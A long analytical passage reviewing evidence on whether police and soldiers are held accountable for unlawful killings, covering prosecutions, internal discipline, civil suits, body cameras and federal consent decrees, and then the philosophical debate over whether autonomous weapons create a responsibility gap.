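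Some of this increase comes from counting officers rather than deaths, because prosecutors now sometimes charge several officers over the same death. Stinson's team also adds older cases when it finds them. The share of all deaths that lead to charges has barely changed. It was about 1% in 2023, according to the Police Violence Report, which uses Mapping Police Violence's data. Juries have not become noticeably more willing to convict either. The conviction rate in concluded cases was 45% in early 2023, by PolitiFact's figures, and 43% in late 2025.

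Several states have changed their laws. Washington no longer requires prosecutors to prove that an officer acted with malice, and California has tightened its rules on deadly force. In Washington, one jury acquitted three Tacoma officers in 2023 over the death of Manuel Ellis, whom police had restrained, and another convicted an officer in nearby Auburn of murder in 2024. Ted Buck, a lawyer who defends police in the state, told Kaste that video leads prosecutors to drop some cases and bring others. He thinks charges are rare because most officers act properly, while Stinson blames hesitant prosecutors and reluctant juries. The charging figures fit both explanations.

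### Why another study found that 72% were convicted

*Empirical Examination of Factors that Influence Official Decisions in Criminal Cases* (Boateng, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) found that about 72% of the officers in its data were convicted. In the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study What Happens When Officers Break the Law*, Boateng called this a sign that the justice system is responsive. The data also came from Stinson, but they cover 6,724 arrests between 2005 and 2011 for every kind of crime. About 58% of the officers were off duty. Nearly a quarter of the arrests were for crimes such as fraud and bribery, and a fifth involved alcohol. An officer charged with killing someone might argue that he made a split-second decision to protect the public, but an officer arrested for drunk driving cannot.

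The 72% also depends on which cases have a known result. The analysis of convictions starts from 3,934 cases. If the 72% refers to those, at least 42% of all the arrests led to a conviction. The true figure is probably between 42% and 72%, because some of the cases without a known result must also have ended in convictions.

Both conviction rates exclude officers who were never charged. Stinson told WPLN, a Nashville radio station, that prosecutors consider charges only if they think a shooting was unjustified, and that some still decline because they expect to lose. More than half of the concluded cases over fatal shootings end without a conviction, even though this filtering should leave only the stronger ones. Boateng and Pryce partly blame qualified immunity for the leniency officers receive, but that doctrine protects officials from civil suits, not from prosecution.

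### Prosecutors who need the police

Local prosecutors depend on police to gather evidence for most of their cases, and a prosecutor who charges an officer may soon need that officer's colleagues as witnesses. The police union may also endorse a candidate in the prosecutor's next election. Trivedi and Van Cleve argue in *To Serve and Protect Each Other* that this dependence leads prosecutors to protect police. One of their examples is Jon Burge, a Chicago police commander who tortured more than 120 Black men, many of whom confessed. Local prosecutors used the confessions and never charged him. By the time federal prosecutors acted in 2008, it was too late to charge him with the torture, so they convicted him of lying about it in a civil case.

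Trivedi and Van Cleve also criticise Bob McCulloch, the prosecutor in the Ferguson case. They say he presented the grand jury with such a weak case against Darren Wilson, the officer who shot Michael Brown, that it declined to indict. Voters replaced McCulloch in 2018 with Wesley Bell, who had promised to address police misconduct, and dozens of Bell's new staff joined the police union in protest. McCulloch may have been too close to the police, but Bell, who was more independent, reopened the case and also brought no charges, announcing in 2020 that he could not prove a crime.

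Who elects the prosecutor seems to affect how often police are charged. Police make many of their arrests in big cities, but most prosecutors answer to a whole county, including suburban voters who rarely meet the city's police. In *Prosecuting Police*, Binder, O'Rourke and Su (2025) compared the districts that contain the 100 largest metropolitan areas. Prosecutors charged police more often where the largest city made up more of the district, and the effect was stronger where more residents were Black. It was not stronger where more residents were Hispanic, and Binder and colleagues attribute this partly to lower voter registration. The pattern remained after they allowed for crime and police violence.

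The two districts with the highest rates, New Orleans and Baltimore, contain no suburbs. In Anzalone (2026), *Political geography impedes criminal prosecution of police*, Binder contrasts them with Fresno County in California, where only a little over half the residents live in the city. Fresno's police shoot unusually many people, and juries in civil suits have awarded large sums to victims' families, but prosecutors charged nobody over those killings. The police union had endorsed both the prosecutor and the mayor, a former police chief.

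Political geography can't be the whole explanation. Philadelphia's prosecutor also answers only to city voters, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Only 10 Philadelphia police officers have been charged in on-duty killings* (2022) found that just ten officers had been charged in such killings in nearly half a century. Three of the cases came after 2018, when Larry Krasner, a former civil rights lawyer, took office. Such a prosecutor may be able to win when only city voters decide, but for decades Philadelphia elected others. In New Orleans, the pressure came partly from officials. In the decade before the study period, a reforming mayor and police chief worked with a long-serving prosecutor who used the threat of charges to make corrupt officers resign. Those resignations would count as failures in a table of convictions, even though they removed the officers.

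In the five states where the government appoints prosecutors, the city's share of the population made no difference. Binder says appointed state prosecutors would depend less on local police but ultimately answer to voters across the state, who may care less about police misconduct than city voters do. New Jersey, one of the five, typically settles such cases with a resignation.

### Independent investigators

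Connecticut has an inspector general who reviews every police shooting. In May 2026 the office charged Joseph Magnano, a Hartford officer who had fired nine shots at Steven Jones, a man in a mental health crisis who was holding a knife. Three officers had been trying to calm Jones, and Magnano fired less than 30 seconds after arriving. The office had charged an officer over an on-duty killing only once before, Brown (2026) reported in *Hartford police officer charged in fatal shooting of Steven Jones*, and a jury had acquitted that officer.

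Ontario's system is older and has produced more cases. Its Special Investigations Unit, created in 1990, investigates deaths, serious injuries and alleged sexual assaults involving the police. It employs former officers but no serving ones, and its director can bring charges without a local prosecutor's approval. Puddister and McNabb followed every case in which the unit brought charges from 2005 to May 2020, which covered 159 incidents and 180 officers. The unit opened about 302 investigations a year, so roughly 3.5% led to charges. That is higher than the American figures for killings, but most of the Ontario charges were for assault, sexual assault or dangerous driving, and only three were for culpable homicide. The published figures do not separate investigations of deaths from the rest, so it is unclear whether Ontario charges a larger share of killings than American prosecutors do.

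After the unit brings a charge, the province's ordinary prosecutors take over. Of the 146 charges that had reached an outcome, prosecutors withdrew 42 without having to explain why, courts acquitted on 48 and dismissed five, and only 51 (35%) ended in a finding of guilt. Driving charges succeeded most often, because physical evidence is easier to obtain. In assault cases the victim was often the only independent witness, and 41.5% of all the incidents involved someone who was allegedly committing a crime at the time. Judges gave officers found guilty of assault an absolute or conditional discharge, the lightest sentence available, in nearly half of cases.

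A low conviction rate does not prove that the unit failed. An investigator who doesn't depend on the police may bring difficult cases that a cautious prosecutor would drop, and so lose a larger share of them. Independence removes the conflict of interest from the investigation and the decision to charge, but it doesn't produce missing witnesses, change the law on reasonable force or make jurors less sympathetic to officers.

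England and Wales also have an independent investigator, but the public prosecution service decides whether to charge. Police there shoot dead only a few people a year, too few to calculate a useful prosecution rate. In 2021 a jury convicted Benjamin Monk, a police officer, of manslaughter for kicking the former footballer Dalian Atkinson in the head after using a Taser on him. It was the first such conviction in more than 30 years. In 2023 prosecutors charged a London officer, Martyn Blake, with murder for shooting Chris Kaba through a car windscreen. So many of Blake's armed colleagues stopped carrying guns in protest that their force asked the army for help. A jury acquitted him the following year after deliberating for about three hours.

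## Discipline, lawsuits and supervision: what changes police behaviour

Few American police officers face a criminal charge over their work, but many face a complaint. In one large city, internal investigators opened a case against 74% of the officers between 2014 and 2021. Officers may also face a civil suit, wear a camera, or work in a department that a federal judge supervises. These forms of accountability are common enough for researchers to measure, and police departments keep detailed records of where each officer went and what happened. Policing therefore offers better evidence than war on whether accountability changes how armed officials behave.

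### Internal discipline

Nearly every large American police department has an internal affairs unit, whose investigators can recommend penalties for individual officers, from counselling to dismissal. Mikdash (2023), in *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force*, tested whether this oversight changes what officers do. The data come from the city mentioned above, which supplied them on condition that she not name it. Its dispatchers must send the nearest officer to each emergency call, so officers who have just received a complaint can't make their behaviour look better by choosing easier calls.

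Mikdash compared the calls that officers attended before and after a complaint, and also compared investigated officers with officers who had never been investigated. Neither comparison showed that a complaint changed how often calls ended in an arrest or the use of force, even when investigators upheld the complaint and the police chief suspended the officer. Her estimates rule out a reduction in force of more than 25%, or more than 12% when the analysis covers a longer period, but a smaller effect is still possible.

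The finding about suspension shows almost nothing about what happens when a department punishes an officer for violence. Investigators upheld 52% of the complaints, but most complaints were probably internal ones about matters such as neglect of duty or gossiping, and the usual penalty was counselling. Only 1% of the upheld complaints, involving about four officers, concerned excessive force.

The study also measures only specific deterrence, not whether the existence of internal affairs restrains every officer. Mikdash counted all force, lawful or not, so a drop in unlawful force could be hard to detect.

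Serious discipline is rare partly because police chiefs have limited power to impose it. Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, blames union contracts and civil service laws, which restrict how a city can punish, transfer or dismiss its officers. He cites a review that found investigators in Philadelphia upheld fewer than 2% of complaints about excessive force.

### Why Chicago looks different

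Research on Chicago is more favourable to discipline. *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) found that officers committed less misconduct after the city upheld a civilian's allegation against them. This was not simply because the officers had moved to desk jobs or started doing less. Rozema and Schanzenbach think it was partly because the officers worried about promotion, pay and desirable assignments.

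The contrast with Mikdash's result may be partly because upheld complaints were much rarer in Chicago. Injustice Watch reports that the city's review authority upheld only 2.4% of the 2002–2014 allegations that Rozema and Schanzenbach analysed. An officer who had seen dozens of complaints fail might sharply raise his estimate of the risk when one succeeded. In Mikdash's city, where investigators upheld half of all complaints and usually ordered counselling, the same finding may have been a routine annoyance. The Chicago allegations also came from civilians, so they concerned how officers treated the public.

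Rozema and Schanzenbach measured later misconduct by further civilian allegations, while Mikdash measured force and arrests. Both findings could be correct, because an officer who learns to explain himself politely may receive fewer complaints while using just as much force. Mikdash's study measures violence better, but Rozema and Schanzenbach's Chicago study is more relevant to discipline for mistreating civilians.

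*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022), another Chicago study, comes close to the ideal test described earlier, in which investigators are assigned at random. The city distributed complaints among supervising investigators almost at random, and some supervisors obtained the sworn statements needed to open a full investigation more often than others. Officers whose cases went to these stricter supervisors received fewer new complaints in the first three months of the investigation. Few cases end in a penalty that quickly, so the officers were probably reacting to the investigation itself. The effect may have faded later, as people's sense of the risk tends to after an arrest.

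*The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera, 2019) reports that officers changed their behaviour without being investigated. Memos from the Chicago police union prompted members to monitor themselves more carefully, and serious complaints fell. The later version, a chapter of Rivera's *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), concentrates on two unexpected court rulings that increased oversight but drew almost no public reaction. In one of them, in 2014, an Illinois appeals court decided that police misconduct files were public records. Reported misconduct fell after the rulings, while crime and police activity stayed the same. This is evidence of general deterrence because the rulings affected the whole force at once, but it comes from one city and again relies on complaints.

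Complaints are an imperfect measure partly because making one can be risky. In *Do civilian complaints against police get punished?*, DeAngelo, Gomies and Romaniuc (2023) analysed 61,230 Chicago criminal cases, including 797 in which the defendant had complained about the police. They estimate that complaining nearly tripled the number of charges. People arrested for serious crimes may be more likely to face many charges and also to complain of rough treatment. To allow for this, DeAngelo and colleagues looked at arrests made within a day of an assault on an officer nearby, when police might be rougher than usual. But officers angry about an assault might also press for more charges, so the estimate could be too high.

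A department could also prevent harm by dismissing its worst officers, even if this deterred nobody else. In *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, Rozema and Schanzenbach found that the 1% of Chicago officers with the worst complaint records generated almost five times the number of payouts in civil rights suits. If that means five times as many as the average officer, this 1% accounted for about 5% of payouts, and dismissing them would leave the other 95%. A study of Chicago complaints by Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan, whose abstract appears in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, similarly concluded that removing officers with predictable problems would probably do little to reduce complaints, so systems that flag such officers need to deter misconduct as well.

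### Who pays when police are sued

Americans can sue for damages under an 1871 federal law when the police violate their rights. These suits are meant to compensate victims and to deter misconduct by making it expensive. They do more to compensate than to deter, because the officer responsible almost never pays.

One obstacle is qualified immunity, which Harmon explains in *Legal Remedies for Police Misconduct*. An officer who violated someone's rights does not owe damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, the victim usually has to find an earlier case where a court condemned very similar conduct. Since 2009, judges have been free to dismiss a suit on this ground without deciding whether the officer broke the law. Such a dismissal sets no precedent, so the next officer who does the same thing can claim the same protection.

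In 2019, a federal appeals court granted immunity to police officers in Fresno, California, whom two businessmen had accused of stealing more than $225,000 while searching their property. The judges called such a theft morally wrong, but they granted immunity because no earlier decision had clearly established that stealing property seized under a warrant violated the Constitution. They left that question open for future cases.

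Qualified immunity ends fewer suits than its critics often assume. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, examined five federal court districts and found 979 suits in which defendants could have claimed it. Judges dismissed only 3.9% of those suits on that ground. That figure does not count people who never sued because lawyers expected to lose. Harmon describes other obstacles for plaintiffs, such as a lack of independent witnesses and jurors' reluctance to second-guess the police.

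Indemnification, where the employer pays what an officer owes, matters more for deterrence. Schwartz found that officers in 44 large police departments paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that went to people who sued them between 2006 and 2011, or less than $200,000 in total. DeAngelo and colleagues cite later work by Schwartz that also put the officers' share below 1%. Officers may still dislike giving evidence or worry about their reputations, but they have little reason to fear losing their savings.

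Since 2020, Colorado has let people sue police officers in state court without qualified immunity being available as a defence. An officer who acted in bad faith can owe 5% of the judgment, up to $25,000. The cap protects officers from financial ruin and leaves their employer to pay nearly all of a large award.

Even if officers don't pay, lawsuits might still lead cities to manage their police better. DeAngelo and colleagues report that New York spent $384 million on settlements in about five years and that Chicago spent roughly $541 million on settlements and outside lawyers between 2011 and 2018. But Schwartz found that the money often comes from a city's general funds, so the police budget may not shrink. Schanzenbach cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found 1,200 officers in the country's 25 largest departments whose conduct had led to at least five payouts each. Those cities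 had the information and a financial reason to act, but the officers kept generating claims.

The effect of payouts on police departments is hard to estimate because the cities that pay the most also tend to have the most misconduct, lawyers and protest. No study described here isolates that effect.

Private insurers and municipal insurance pools may have more influence, at least over small towns, since most big cities pay their own claims. The law professor John Rappaport interviewed people in the industry and found that insurers sometimes required new policies on force, extra training or the removal of particular officers. A small town cannot easily ignore these demands, because one large verdict could bankrupt it. The small city of Maywood, California, disbanded its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance, partly because of claims against the police. But interviews and examples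 like this don't establish how often insurers reduce violence.

### Body cameras

Body cameras, which the public pays for, may make punishment of officers more certain by recording evidence. In an early trial in Rialto, California, researchers randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Officers used force about twice as often on shifts without them, but the trial covered 988 shifts in a small department, with only about 25 uses of force in all.

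The trial in Washington, DC, was much larger. Between 2015 and 2016, researchers working with the city government randomly assigned more than 2,000 officers to receive cameras immediately or later. Over at least seven months, they found no detectable difference between the two groups in use of force, civilian complaints or arrests.

One possible reason the cameras made little difference is that officers without them often worked beside colleagues who had them, so both groups may have behaved as though someone was recording. Washington's police had also completed a federal reform programme several years earlier, which may have left less misconduct to prevent. Officers may also stop noticing a camera if supervisors rarely watch the footage. The trial therefore shows that adding cameras to a large, already reformed department achieved little, but a badly run department might respond differently.

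Reviews that combine many studies of body-worn cameras find at most a modest effect. In 2020, Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force, although complaints fell. In 2021, Morgan Williams and colleagues found about 17% fewer complaints and 10% less force. Neither team could fully explain why complaints fell. Officers may have treated people better, but people may also have dropped weak or false complaints once they knew there was a recording.

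AIR's *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints* combined 18 studies of cameras, training, federal oversight and other reforms. On average, use of force was 11% lower and complaints were 18% lower, but neither result was statistically significant. The reductions were significant where officers or departments had volunteered, but not where participation was compulsory. AIR concludes that motivation is critical, but departments that volunteer for a reform may already be improving.

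Body cameras may help investigators more than they change officers' conduct on the street. Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, found that after Chicago introduced cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and disciplined more officers. If the added discipline deters misconduct, cameras could have a delayed effect that a trial of several months would miss.

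### Federal investigations and court supervision

Since 1994, the Department of Justice has had the power to investigate a police department for a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. Campbell's *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (2025) counts more than 70 such investigations. Officials review records and training, interview officers and residents, and may ride along on patrol. If they find a pattern of violations, they usually negotiate a consent decree, a reform agreement that a federal judge can enforce. An independent monitor often reports to the judge on progress. The city pays for the reforms, which can cost millions of dollars, and officers must work under new rules on matters such as force, stops, training and complaints.

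Goh (2020) compared deaths caused by more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016. The federal government had intervened in 36 of them, with widely varying results:

| Federal action | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Opened an investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Letter of advice with no legal force | 85% more |

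Goh suggests that departments may have seen an advice letter as a mild penalty and not changed their practices. That could explain a lack of improvement, but hardly an 85% increase. Since the 36 departments are divided among four kinds of intervention, a few deaths can change these percentages a lot. Investigations also tend to follow a high-profile incident, so deaths might have fallen anyway, as with the ICC's investigations. The results are consistent with monitors making decrees effective, but they are not strong evidence for it.

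*Do consent decrees adequately address police misconduct?* (2017) describes research by Powell and colleagues suggesting that decrees may also modestly reduce civil rights suits against police departments. PORAC, which represents police officers and wants judges to return control to cities sooner, objects in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) that nobody has comprehensively shown that the current model consistently works. It is right that the evidence is patchy.

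Some effects may take decades to appear. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians* found that the threat of a lawsuit over discrimination in police hiring reduced killings of non-white civilians in the long run. After 25 years, the threatened departments were also more diverse and arrested non-white people at lower rates. These lawsuits concerned hiring and did not punish anyone for using force.

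Oakland, California, shows how slow supervision can be. In 2000, a new officer reported that four colleagues, known as the Riders, had beaten people and planted evidence. Juries convicted none of the three who stood trial, and the fourth fled. But 119 people sued, and in 2003 the city agreed to pay them $11 million and carry out dozens of reforms under a federal judge. The judge ended his supervision on 29 September 2026, after 23 years and 16 police chiefs (ABC News, *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years*, 2026). Oakland had met all 51 requirements for the first time that May, but by September it was again failing to finish enough of its serious misconduct investigations on time.

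Discipline has also been an obstacle in Baltimore. In October 2026, a judge praised the police department's progress but refused to release it from its consent decree until it addressed its officer shortage and overhauled its disciplinary system (Mann, 2026, *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree*). Decrees can have limited power over discipline because, as Schanzenbach notes, they regularly state that they do not override union contracts. A judge may therefore be able to order new training but not change how the city fires officers.

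The federal government has largely stopped using this power. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it was dropping its lawsuits against the police in Louisville and Minneapolis, closing investigations of six other forces, and retracting its earlier findings against all eight. It argued that those findings relied on flawed methods and that decrees handed control of local police to unelected officials. It also began reviewing more than a dozen existing decrees, though it would need a judge's agreement to end them, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*. Louisville and Minneapolis had both begun their own reforms.

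### Does oversight make police withdraw?

Police unions and some economists warn that officers under scrutiny will protect themselves by doing less, and that crime will then rise. Los Angeles provides some of the clearest evidence that officers do less. Its police department increased oversight in 1998, around the time of a corruption scandal, and relaxed it in late 2002. Prendergast (2021) found that arrests per reported crime fell by 40% and later returned to their original level. Arrests for drugs and prostitution fell by almost half. Officers called their new approach "drive and wave". The county sheriff's department, which policed neighbouring areas, showed no such change.

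The economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied how federal investigations of police departments affected crime. Where an investigation followed a viral incident of police violence, as in Baltimore, Chicago and Ferguson, crime rose sharply. They estimated almost 900 additional homicides in five cities over two years. They attributed the increase to a sudden drop in police activity, and reported that contacts between police and civilians in Chicago fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation began. Where there had been no viral incident, homicide and total crime fell slightly.

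If investigations themselves caused officers to withdraw, crime should have risen in both groups of cities. The contrast suggests that the cause was public anger, alone or combined with the investigation. Ba and Rivera make the same distinction within Chicago, where the quiet court rulings reduced complaints without affecting crime, but a major scandal was followed by more crime and fewer stops. A scandal can also change civilians' behaviour, for example by making witnesses less willing to help the police. Some of Chicago's drop in recorded contacts came from a much longer form that officers had to complete for each stop from January 2016.

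Seattle allows a cleaner test because the federal investigation there in 2011 caused little public outrage. Campbell found that officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative while it lasted. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops before the investigation but more than 90% of the reduction, so officers seem to have given up the stops that contributed least to safety. They also wrote 26% longer arrest reports. Campbell had no data on complaints, so could not test whether misconduct fell too.

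*The Effect of Enforcement Pullbacks on Crime*, by Weisburst and her co-authors, reports a similar pattern: after a police officer died on duty, colleagues made fewer arrests for a time, especially for minor offences, but crime did not rise. Officers therefore do pull back in response to some kinds of oversight, but this doesn't always make the public less safe. The danger seems greatest when oversight coincides with a scandal, which is also when politicians are most likely to demand it.

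### Ranking the instruments

The table ranks the instruments by the strength of the evidence about them, strongest first. A high rank does not mean a large effect.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | Best evidence | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | Taxpayers; officers whom the footage incriminates | Many randomised trials, including Washington, DC | Little or no reduction in force; fewer complaints |
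| Internal investigation and discipline | The accused officer | Near-random assignment of calls (Mikdash) and of investigators (*Strengthening Police Oversight*) | No detectable change in force; fewer complaints in Chicago |
| Wider scrutiny of officers' records | All officers | Before-and-after study of unexpected events in one city (Ba and Rivera) | Fewer serious complaints, with no rise in crime |
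| Federal investigation and court supervision | The city and its police department | Comparisons of a few dozen departments (Goh) | Possibly fewer deaths, mainly where a monitor is present |
| Civil suits | The city or its insurer | Studies of who pays, interviews with insurers | Unknown; little direct threat to officers |

Of the researchers cited here, only Rozema and Schanzenbach found an improvement from punishing individual officers, and even there an upheld complaint may have mattered mainly because of its effect on the officer's career. The other improvements followed changes in what someone could find out about officers, or in the rules and people governing their work. Training is another change of this kind. Researchers led by Robin Engel studied the Louisville police as the department trained one division after another to calm confrontations and keep a safe distance, and estimated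 that use of force fell by 28%. Federal investigators still reported serious abuses there a few years later.

Departments so rarely punish officers severely for violence that researchers have had almost no chance to measure the effect, so the evidence doesn't show that punishment cannot work. We also can't fully separate the effects of new rules and better information from the threat of consequences. Chicago's officers had careers to protect when outsiders gained access to their files, and courts can hold cities in contempt for ignoring a decree. In Goh's data, the departments that received only advice showed no improvement.

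## Does a weak human record defeat the responsibility-gap argument?

If states seldom punish soldiers or police officers for unlawful killings, giving their work to machines may reduce accountability only slightly. Kevin Jon Heller made the fullest case for this view in 2023. Whether it defeats the responsibility-gap argument depends on why accountability is supposed to matter, and the argument's supporters have given more than one reason.

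### Heller's comparison

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill in ways nobody intended or foresaw, and that no court could then convict anyone. He argues that this responsibility gap counts against the weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

In many cases, Heller sees no gap. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon to massacre prisoners is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, and the weapon's records will probably contain some trace of the order. Critics reply that so many people help to build and deploy such a weapon that each can blame the others. Heller thinks the number of people involved could make a conviction easier, because a court needs only one person with a guilty mind. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could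 make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. But an accomplice normally has to assist somebody else's crime, and on these facts neither the officer nor the machine committed one.

Errors that nobody foresaw leave a responsibility gap, but soldiers make them too. Wind carries a bomb from a military base into a village. A missile crew fires at an ammunition depot just before dozens of civilians arrive there. A soldier mistakes a stuffed toy for a grenade and shoots a child. Neither these people nor their commanders are guilty of a war crime. For Heller, then, the question is whether machines would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

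He finds that the machine adds a gap of its own only when someone is guilty, nobody can work out who, and their group has no superior who could answer for it. Otherwise, he says, prosecutors could still charge a commander. He relies on a 2006 judgment in the case of Naser Orić, which held that prosecutors need not name the offenders if they clearly came from a unit under the commander's control. But Orić later won his appeal because the trial judges had not established what crime his subordinate was guilty of. Even if prosecutors need not name the offender, they must still prove the crime, and it is hard to prove that an unidentified person had a guilty mind.

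The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) argued in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that a principle allowing no responsibility gaps is "untenable in practice", and that rare killings for which nobody is responsible do not by themselves justify a ban. Few people would forbid cruise missiles because one might malfunction and kill a family. But Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so Müller's argument counts against banning a weapon only if such deaths are rare.

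Simpson and Müller (2015) went further in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, arguing that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. A weapon that protected soldiers by endangering more civilians would presumably fail their test, even if its users clearly accepted responsibility.

Heller's test compares numbers of killings, which can give a different answer from comparing shares. Suppose that soldiers in one campaign kill 100 people they should not have, and that machines doing the same work would kill 60.

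| Invented campaign | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate unlawful killings | 20 | 0 |
| Killings by mistake | 80 | 60 |
| Killings for which someone is punished | 5 | 0 |
| Killings for which nobody is punished | 95 | 60 |

The machines leave fewer unpunished killings, so they pass Heller's test. But the share of killings that go unpunished rises from 95% to 100%, and whether that matters depends on what the five lost punishments were for.

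### Can the two gaps be compared?

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller, along with his rejoinder. One reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, is by Marta Bo, an international lawyer who also co-wrote the 2022 report on human responsibility for autonomous weapons. Bo agrees that soldiers' mistakes already go unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. She argues that war-crimes law deals mainly with intended harm, governments have lacked the will to address the rest, and armed forces assume that some mistakes are bound to happen. Because people made these choices and could make different ones, she refuses to treat the present gap as the standard for machines.

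Heller's argument doesn't require the gap in human accountability to be inevitable. A government deciding this year whether to replace its gun crews has to compare machines with crews who answer to its existing courts, not to better ones it might create. Bo's point is stronger when the choice would be hard to reverse, because an army that has disbanded its gun crews gains nothing from later learning how to hold them to account.

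Bo also doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors. Most armed forces plan to combine people and software. People label the data that train a targeting system and choose its assumptions, for example that someone who regularly changes phone numbers may be a fighter. The system's output then influences what an analyst approves. She cites the idea of a forced error, in which a person makes a mistake that earlier decisions in the system had made inevitable. There are also few statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so it is unclear what to compare a machine's accuracy rate with.

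The strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. An old label in a database, software that prepared targets quickly and staff who reportedly ignored warnings may all have contributed, so attributing the deaths to only one kind of error would be arbitrary. But researchers could still compare whole systems by counting civilian deaths per strike, and sanctions per civilian death, in units with and without the software. That comparison would be crude, but it wouldn't require dividing each error between person and machine.

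Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war, object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. One of his sources claimed that a scanner could identify weapons with nearly 95% certainty, a figure they traced to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They argue that actual targeting systems emphasise speed, and cite a report that users of the American military's Project Maven could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour. Their objection corrects Heller's optimism but leaves his method intact, because a fair comparison would use real machines, which might do worse than soldiers. Supporters of the responsibility-gap argument should likewise compare machines with courts as they are.

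Schwarz and Renic's other objection is to comparing machines with human soldiers at all. They argue that the laws of war presuppose flawed human beings who understand what killing means and can take responsibility for it, which a machine cannot do however accurately it shoots. If that is right, no figure about human soldiers could justify using a machine.

Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that his position is open to refutation, and that he would join the campaign for a ban if machines never came to obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do. The state that wants to use the weapon bears the burden of proof for each type of combat. He accepts Bo's point that people and machines often work together, but notes that some forces, such as Ukraine's, already use drones that replace the human pilot. Whether software helps or misleads its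 users is an empirical question, because people also ignore good recommendations.

Heller thinks it is a weakness in his critics' position that no evidence could refute it. That is not much of an objection to a moral principle, but someone who thinks machine killing is wrong whatever the human record shows cannot also support that view by claiming that states hold soldiers to account.

Heller's rejoinder covers five topics, but not the accountability gap. It defends comparing how well soldiers and machines obey the law, which is a separate issue from who is held accountable when they break it. The rejoinder therefore doesn't answer Bo's claim that states could narrow the accountability gap for humans.

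### Restraint or an answer

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) separates practical worries about autonomous weapons, such as abuse by governments, from the claim that the responsibility gap makes the weapons wrong in principle. People use the responsibility-gap argument both as a practical worry and as an objection in principle, and the human record affects each version differently.

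In the deterrence version of the argument, accountability matters because it prevents killings. Heller reads the argument mainly this way, as a claim that soldiers become more likely to commit war crimes if war criminals go unpunished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly worry that the designers, regulators and operators of AI have less reason to prevent harm if they can legitimately avoid blame.

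The human record is directly relevant to the deterrence version of the argument, because machines can only remove a restraint that exists. There is some evidence that trials restrain governments that need foreign approval, but almost none that they restrain ordinary soldiers in well-equipped armies. The deterrence version therefore lacks support, but it isn't refuted, because conviction rates can be low even when deterrence works. Its supporters can't just assume that soldiers hold back for fear of a court-martial.

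On the answerability version of the argument, it matters that someone can rightly be made to answer for a death, whether or not this prevents other deaths. Rare punishment is then a failure to enforce responsibility that still exists, just as people who evade a tax still owe it even if the state rarely collects it. The relatives of the dead at Haditha could accuse particular marines, and the outcome of the trials gave them a second grievance. When Australian police charged Oliver Schulz 11 years after the killing he is accused of, there was still someone to put on trial.

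So the scarcity of convictions does not rebut the answerability version of the argument. Heller's reply is better because it relies on the law itself, which excuses honest mistakes. If a soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank is not guilty of anything, the lack of a conviction is not a failure of enforcement. For that kind of death, the responsibility gap exists for human soldiers in principle as well as in practice.

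But answering for a death can mean explaining the decision to kill, as well as standing trial. After the gunship attack on the hospital in Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew why they had chosen that building. If a machine had chosen it, an officer could explain why he launched the machine, and an engineer might explain how it classified the building, but nobody could give their own reasons for firing on the hospital. The answerability version of the argument therefore survives Heller's reply, though its claim is narrower than Sparrow's. It holds that using machines removes the person who can account for the particular decision to kill. Victims' families rarely hear that account even now, but this is a reason to give it to them rather than to remove anyone who could provide it.

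Some people also claim that victims are owed condemnation of the wrong done to them. Rare convictions don't refute this claim either, but it applies to fewer deaths. A court can condemn a murder or a reckless attack, but if everyone took proper care and a civilian still died, there is no wrongdoer to condemn, whether a soldier or a machine fired.

### Philosophers who see no gap

Several philosophers deny that responsibility gaps arise. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) lists Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler and his colleagues among them. A common argument is that people who use a machine carelessly are to blame for what it does, even if they could not predict it. Himmelreich also argues that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, at least when they can choose not to deploy it.

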